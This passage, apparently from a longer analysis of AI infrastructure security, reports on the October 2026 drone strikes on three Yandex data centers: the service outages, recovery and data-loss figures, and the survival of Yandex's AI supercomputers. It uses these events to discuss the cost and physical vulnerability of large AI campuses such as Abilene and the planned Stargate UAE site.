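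In October, drones hit three sites belonging to Yandex, Russia's largest internet company. The Insider's *Drones attack two Yandex data centers in two days* (2026) reports that a strike and a fire stopped the Sasovo data center on October 8. The next day, another strike knocked out several modules at Kaluga, which Yandex had called its most powerful data center in Russia. *Drones Strike Third Yandex Data Centre, Disrupts 80+ Services Across Russia* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the third strike took a site in the Vladimir region offline.

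The Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* reports that the strikes disrupted email, payments and navigation across Russia, and describes them as retaliation for Russian strikes on Ukrainian data centers. *Russian AI Giant Yandex Hit By Second Drone Strike In Two Days* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that President Zelensky did not claim the strikes at first, but said that Ukraine always responded "in mirror-like fashion".

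Yandex recovered its services faster than AWS recovered its Gulf regions. By October 29, three weeks after the first strike, it had restored the key functions of all its services, according to *«Яндекс» после атак на дата-центры восстановил ключевые функции всех сервисов* (2026) in the Russian business daily Vedomosti. In Meduza's *Yandex admits it cannot restore nearly 3% of customer data* (2026), the company said it had recovered 97.16% of the data customers kept in its cloud. The other 2.84% was permanently lost. It was on badly damaged equipment, and those customers had no backups on the platform.

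Yandex's consumer storage service took longer to recover, but its recovery was more complete. Vedomosti's *«Яндекс» рассказал, как проходило восстановление после атак ВСУ на ЦОДы* (2026) reported on December 2 that the company had restored access to 99.99% of the service's files. All these figures come from Yandex, which wants to keep its customers, so they are better evidence that most services returned than of exactly how much was lost.

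The three supercomputers Yandex uses to train AI models apparently survived. Two of them had been at Sasovo, and the Council on Foreign Relations expected the strikes to set back Russian AI because Russia could not easily replace their American chips. Yandex said on October 26 that all three were unharmed and that it had moved them to more secure locations (The Moscow Times, *Yandex Supercomputers Unscathed After Ukrainian Strikes, Company Says*, 2026). They were still offline, so a strike can stop AI training for weeks even if it destroys no chips.

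A similar interruption would be expensive at a large campus, which is also much harder to move than three supercomputers. At the depreciation rate assumed earlier for Abilene, three idle weeks would cost about $360 million and six idle months about $3.1 billion. These figures exclude repairs and the value of the delayed work.

Tom's Hardware's *Russia’s Google says nearly 3% of its data was lost* reports that Yandex has since added availability zones at secret locations and turned backups on by default. Secrecy may help protect a modest building, but a campus of thousands of acres with its own power plant is visible in satellite images.

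The planned Stargate campus in the United Arab Emirates most plainly shows the limits of a fence at this level. Its original design covered ten square miles, or 6,400 acres, and a square of that area would need about 20 km of fence. Iran has threatened to attack it. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, the plan is reportedly under review. Sensors and guards could still keep thieves and saboteurs out of such a campus, but its safety from missiles depends on its location, air defenses that only a government can provide, and how much of the work can continue elsewhere.
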